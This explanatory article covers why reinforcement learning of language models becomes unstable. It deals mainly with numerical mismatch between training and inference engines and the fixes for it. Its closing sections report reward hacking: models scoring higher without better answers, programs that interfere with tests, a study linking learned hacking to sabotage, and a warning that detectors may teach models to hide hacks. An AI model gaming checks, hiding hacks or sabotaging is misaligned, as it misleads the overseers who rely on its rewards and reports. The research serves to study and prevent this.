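Part of the mismatch comes from kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU. The two engines often use different kernels, and a single kernel may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Order matters because computers round after each addition. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2. The 16-bit formats used in training are much more precise, but a model performs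 billions of additions, and small differences add up over a long response.

Mixture-of-experts models have another source of mismatch. Each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. When two experts are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks, sending the token through different weights. Ma and colleagues compared the two engines on about 20 million tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B. About 10 percent of routing decisions differed, and 94 percent of tokens went through a different expert in at least one layer. The average divergence between the engines was 2.4 times as large as in Qwen3-8B, which has no experts.

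Some systems also let the inference engine keep generating text with old weights while training updates the model. This saves time, but it adds a difference between the model generating the text and the model being trained that would exist even with perfect arithmetic.

### Removing the mismatch

Testing whether mismatch alone can cause a collapse requires a run without it. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, an inference engine that uses the same model code and kernels as the training engine and always adds numbers in the same order. Its probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit.

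In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B twice on math problems, once with vLLM and once with VeXact. They used REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that makes one update per batch and has no clipping that could hide the effect.

| Inference engine | Training reward | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, at its best | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
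| VeXact, end of the comparison | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The vLLM run improved until step 280 and then got worse, while the VeXact run kept improving. The mismatch was the only intended difference between the runs, so this is much better evidence that it caused the decline than a log in which mismatch and failure appear together. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, gave a similar result. However, the larger model was compared in only one pair of runs, and all the training data were mathematical.

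### A failure in two stages

GRPO compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the response. The software can take the older probability from the inference engine or have the training engine recompute it. The VeXact study tried both with Qwen3-1.7B.

| Older probability | Training reward |
|---|---|
| VeXact, where both engines agree | Stays around 0.93 |
| Recomputed by the training engine | Falls from 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650, partly recovers, falls again after step 1,610 and is near zero after step 1,665 |
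| Taken from vLLM | Falls to about 0.4 and doesn't reach zero |

The last stage of the recomputed run took only about 55 steps, but the problem began more than 1,000 steps earlier. Runs using VeXact also stayed stable with two other random seeds.

The researchers looked for a warning in the KL divergence, an average measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. With recomputation, it stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, even as the reward fell by half. A likely reason is that both sets of probabilities came from the training engine, so the comparison measured how far the model had moved since it wrote the response but left out the gap between the engines. Cancellation between positive and negative differences is a less likely reason, because only one of the two estimates allows it and both stayed flat.

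A problem appeared when the researchers separated tokens by the sign of their advantage and calculated each token's contribution to the loss with both versions of the older probability. The two results matched under VeXact but differed under vLLM, where the shift was larger for tokens with a negative advantage. An average over the whole batch can therefore look normal while the updates already have a systematic bias.

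Taking the older probability from vLLM fixes that comparison, but the training engine still computes the gradient. In the first ten steps of a run on school math problems, 17.3 percent of tokens changed probability in the opposite direction to their advantage. With VeXact, none did. This is surprising because updates for different tokens change the same weights and can interfere with each other even without a mismatch.

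Other teams found a warning by comparing the two engines directly. In Ma and colleagues' fastest failure, the engines' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for over 10 percent of tokens after step 60. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, also saw the gap grow before each collapse. For some tokens, one engine's probability approached 1 while the other's approached 0.

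### How a small bias builds up

Marek and Ryabinin explain how small differences can compound. Suppose there are two possible tokens, A and B, and every response earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The training engine gives A a probability of 0.5. Each time the model writes A, the update raises A's score by 0.5, and each time it writes B, the update lowers A's score by 0.5. If both engines agree, these changes cancel on average. If the inference engine instead writes A 60 percent of the time, the average change is

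0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.1.

The model becomes more likely to write A even though A received no extra reward. Marek and Ryabinin call this "drift". The software then copies the new weights to the inference engine, whose bias may again favor A, and the process repeats.

GRPO's advantages average to zero within a group, but this doesn't remove drift at individual tokens. The expected advantage is positive after a promising start, where drift pulls the model toward the inference engine's probabilities, and negative after a mistake, where drift pushes the model away from them.

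The researchers tested this by altering the inference engine's weights while training Qwen3-1.7B. Training was least stable when every reward was 0 or 1, and most stable when they subtracted the group average from each reward, as their account predicts. Some of their evidence comes from exaggerated mismatches, because they had trouble finding natural ones large enough to distinguish between the best remedies in short experiments.

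### Correcting the updates

Importance sampling multiplies each token's update by π_train / π_rollout, so a token with probability 0.45 under π_train and 0.50 under π_rollout gets a weight of 0.9. On average this removes the bias in the choice of the next token, but a few tokens can receive very large weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the disagreements between the two probabilities in a trained mixture-of-experts model. Its upper limit on the random error in an update was more than twenty times as high with exact correction as with no correction.

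Most recipes therefore cap the weights, often at 2, which brings back some of the bias. Yu and colleagues lower the cap for tokens the model is more certain about, and their version had the best average accuracy on all three models they tested. Another option is to discard a whole response when the engines' probabilities for it differ too much.

These corrections have had mixed results. Qi and colleagues tested them on 1,460 math problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20 and 80 percent of the time, so a sound algorithm should reach nearly 100 percent accuracy in training. In one software framework, training accuracy peaked at 73 percent without correction and 82 percent with capped token weights before both runs collapsed. Discarding responses kept training stable, but training was slow and accuracy reached only 95 percent. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment,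 capped token weights prevented the collapse, while most other versions of importance sampling only postponed it.

The VeXact study found that capping token weights and rejecting bad responses together came close to the run without mismatch. Developers still have to choose the thresholds, and without an exact run for comparison, they can't easily tell whether a correction prevents the failure or only delays it.

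The best correction also depends on where the mismatch comes from. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown for 40 steps with two kinds of faulty inference engine. One stored numbers in 8 bits, and the other kept the initial weights throughout. Marek and Ryabinin's score centering method subtracts the drift from each update. The table gives test accuracy in percent, which started at 8.2 and reached 46.5 with a normal engine.

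| Correction | 8-bit engine | Outdated engine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Capped importance sampling | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |

Importance sampling itself can stop working abruptly. With the larger Qwen3-1.7B and outdated model weights, it kept training on course for ten steps. At step 11, the importance weights became so uneven that the batch's effective sample size fell below half its token count. From then on, the model diverged rapidly from the normally trained one.

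### Replaying routes and changing the number format

Routing replay removes the part of the mismatch caused by mixture-of-experts routing. The inference engine records which experts it used for each token, and the training engine uses the same ones. This halved the average divergence in Qwen3-30B-A3B, bringing it nearly to the level of the model without experts. Ma and colleagues compared routing replay with importance sampling in runs of 180 steps.

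| Starting model | Correction | Best average score, in percent | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | None | 62.2 | Step 60 |
| Fine-tuned | Capped importance sampling | 66.2 | Step 105 |
| Fine-tuned | Routing replay | 71.8 | None |
| Base | None | 61.7 | Step 105 |
| Base | Capped importance sampling | 69.2 | None |
| Base | Routing replay | 70.7 | None |

Replay also prevented a collapse on software engineering tasks, where plain GRPO failed after about 90 steps. It slowed training by only about 3 percent. It can't help models without experts, and it doesn't remove the other rounding differences.

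Qi and colleagues instead blame the number format. They replaced bfloat16 with FP16, which also has 16 bits but uses more of them for precision, so neighboring values are eight times closer together. This made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller. On the 1,460 problems, training accuracy reached 99 percent, and algorithms that had behaved very differently in bfloat16 performed almost the same. Training in bfloat16 was also stable if the inference engine used 32-bit numbers, but generating the rollouts then took nearly three times as long.

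The drawback of FP16 is that it can't store numbers above about 65,500, while bfloat16 can store values up to about 10³⁸. Qi and colleagues expected that very large models might exceed FP16's limit, and *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a report by the online retailer Shopee, describes severe overflow in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Shopee used routing replay instead, which reduced the discrepancy by about a factor of ten.

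### Whether training makes the mismatch grow

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues disputed the idea that mismatch is only rounding noise that better arithmetic can fix. In their runs, the mismatch grew with the gradient norm, and reducing the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch small without changing the arithmetic. Switching to FP16 did not prevent the collapse of Qwen3-4B-Base. They suspect that training moves the weights into regions where small numerical differences have larger effects, but they didn't test this directly.

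To prevent the collapse, they halve the learning rate repeatedly until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. They make the first cut at about 1.8 times the step at which response length jumps. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a first cut at step 125 or 204 prevented the collapse, but one at step 250 came too late. For Qwen3-8B-Base, whose responses jumped in length near step 90, a first cut at step 160 worked best. Both runs remained stable and reached higher peak accuracy than runs with a constant learning rate.

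The factor of 1.8 comes from only two models of the same family, so other models may need a different one. A rapid increase in response length is also an ambiguous warning, because it can happen in healthy runs, as it did with Qwen on Countdown. Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst-case error in the gradient grows with the square of response length. Tripling the length could multiply this worst-case error by nine, but the actual error may be far smaller.

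Li and colleagues' October 2026 experiments separate the two parts of the mismatch. With the 8-bit engine, the numerical part stayed at about 0.02 per token for all 40 steps. With outdated weights, the gap grew about a hundredfold, because every update moved the model further from the version that generated the rollouts. These results seem to support the rounding view, with growth coming only from old weights, but old weights can't explain the growth in Zhang and colleagues' runs, which made one update per batch. Li and colleagues also kept their runs short to avoid a collapse, so they may have missed later growth in the numerical part.

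Both views could be partly right, with rounding starting the problem and training amplifying it. That would explain why VeXact's exact arithmetic and a lower learning rate each prevented a collapse without the other. The results with FP16 still conflict. Qi and colleagues found it stable across several models, including Qwen3-14B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, so the failure in Zhang and colleagues' experiment may depend on other settings. Running VeXact with that experiment's exact recipe would show whether training still collapses when the mismatch is zero.

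### Rewards that rise without progress

A reward curve can also jump when the model's answers haven't improved. DeepSeek reports that in its work on R1, it used a learned reward model to score responses for helpfulness. As training continued, this reward rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. The model had learned to get higher scores without giving better answers, a failure known as reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final reinforcement learning stage.

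Automatic checkers have no preferences to exploit, but they can accept wrong answers. A program may pass every test without solving the problem, for example by interfering with the tests. If the checker accepts all correct answers, the average reward is

reward = c + h,

where c is the share of correct responses and h is the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts. If c falls from 40 to 30 percent while h rises from 5 to 50 percent, the reward climbs from 45 to 80 percent even though the model has become worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training with an imperfect checker has exactly this effect.

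Random checker errors mostly slow learning until they pass the threshold in Rad and colleagues' model. A loophole does more damage because it earns reward every time the model uses it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures this damage by training models with deliberately weakened checkers on a task where a program can compute the true reward for every rollout. One of these checkers lowered the true reward in every repeated run compared with training on the exact reward, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs.

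### When hacking takes over

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied the timing of reward hacking in 325 training runs on LeetCode programming problems. The runs used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and left one of two known loopholes open. The paper defines onset as the first step at which at least half the rollouts exploit the loophole.

Some models that hacked more often before training took much longer to reach this point than models that had hardly hacked at all. The onset also varied with the learning rate, and hacking took over sooner when training moved from easy to hard problems or used more rollouts per problem.

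GRPO treats a rare hack just like a rare correct answer. If the model hacks once in 1,000 attempts, going from 16 to 64 rollouts per group raises the chance that a group contains a hack from 1.6 to 6.2 percent and roughly doubles the advantage of a lone hack. Larger groups also help the model find rare correct solutions, so they can speed up real progress.

Chance also affects when hacking begins. For each of eight recipes, Deng and colleagues used the median onset in five runs to predict the median in five others with the same settings, and the prediction was off by 23.5 percent on average. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, was off by 11.3 percent when it predicted onset in the larger one. It tracks how often the model solves, hacks or fails each problem, and lets success on one problem affect the others. When they used it to choose a better order for the same problems,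 training continued almost twice as long before hacking took over.

Crossing this threshold doesn't show that the change was sudden, just as it doesn't for problems that flip from unsolved to solved. The method also covers only hacks that a detector can recognize, and an undetected hack would look like progress.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a disagreement about where hacking comes from. One view is that RLVR is robust to checker errors and that models inherit any hacking from earlier training. The other is that RLVR amplifies hacking, even when earlier training contained only a trace of it. The paper's experiments suggest that a loophole can spread fast because a general trick can earn rewards on many problems at once, so the updates from those problems reinforce each other, whereas a correct solution often helps with only a few other problems. Hacking increased when the same trick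 worked on more of the problems, and this effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model.

In a November 2025 Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about possible reward hacks, then trained it in real coding environments with known weaknesses. When the model learned to hack, its harmful behavior on separate tests, including sabotage, also increased sharply. Because the researchers supplied the hacks, the study doesn't show that a model would discover them unaided. But training never rewarded sabotage, so a misleading jump in reward can coincide with a real change in the model's behavior elsewhere.

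Developers could add a hack detector to the reward, but Deng and colleagues warn that this may teach the model to hide its hacks. A separate test that never influences training avoids that incentive. If the reward jumps while the score on that test stays flat or falls, the model has probably learned to satisfy the checker instead of solving the problems.
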